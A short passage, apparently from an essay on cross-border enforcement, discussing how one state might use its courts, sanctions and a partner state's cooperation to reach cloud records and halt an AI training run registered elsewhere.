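D can still refuse to recognise B's authority within its own borders. Its courts could order a cloud company with offices in D to hand over records from C, even if a court in B had forbidden the company to do so. D could also put sanctions on the people who run B's company register, as Britain and the EU did with Intershipping. But D would need to persuade C to act before inspectors could enter the building or the training run could be stopped. C could take B off its list, but under a decree like Bahrain's the removal would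 not take effect immediately.
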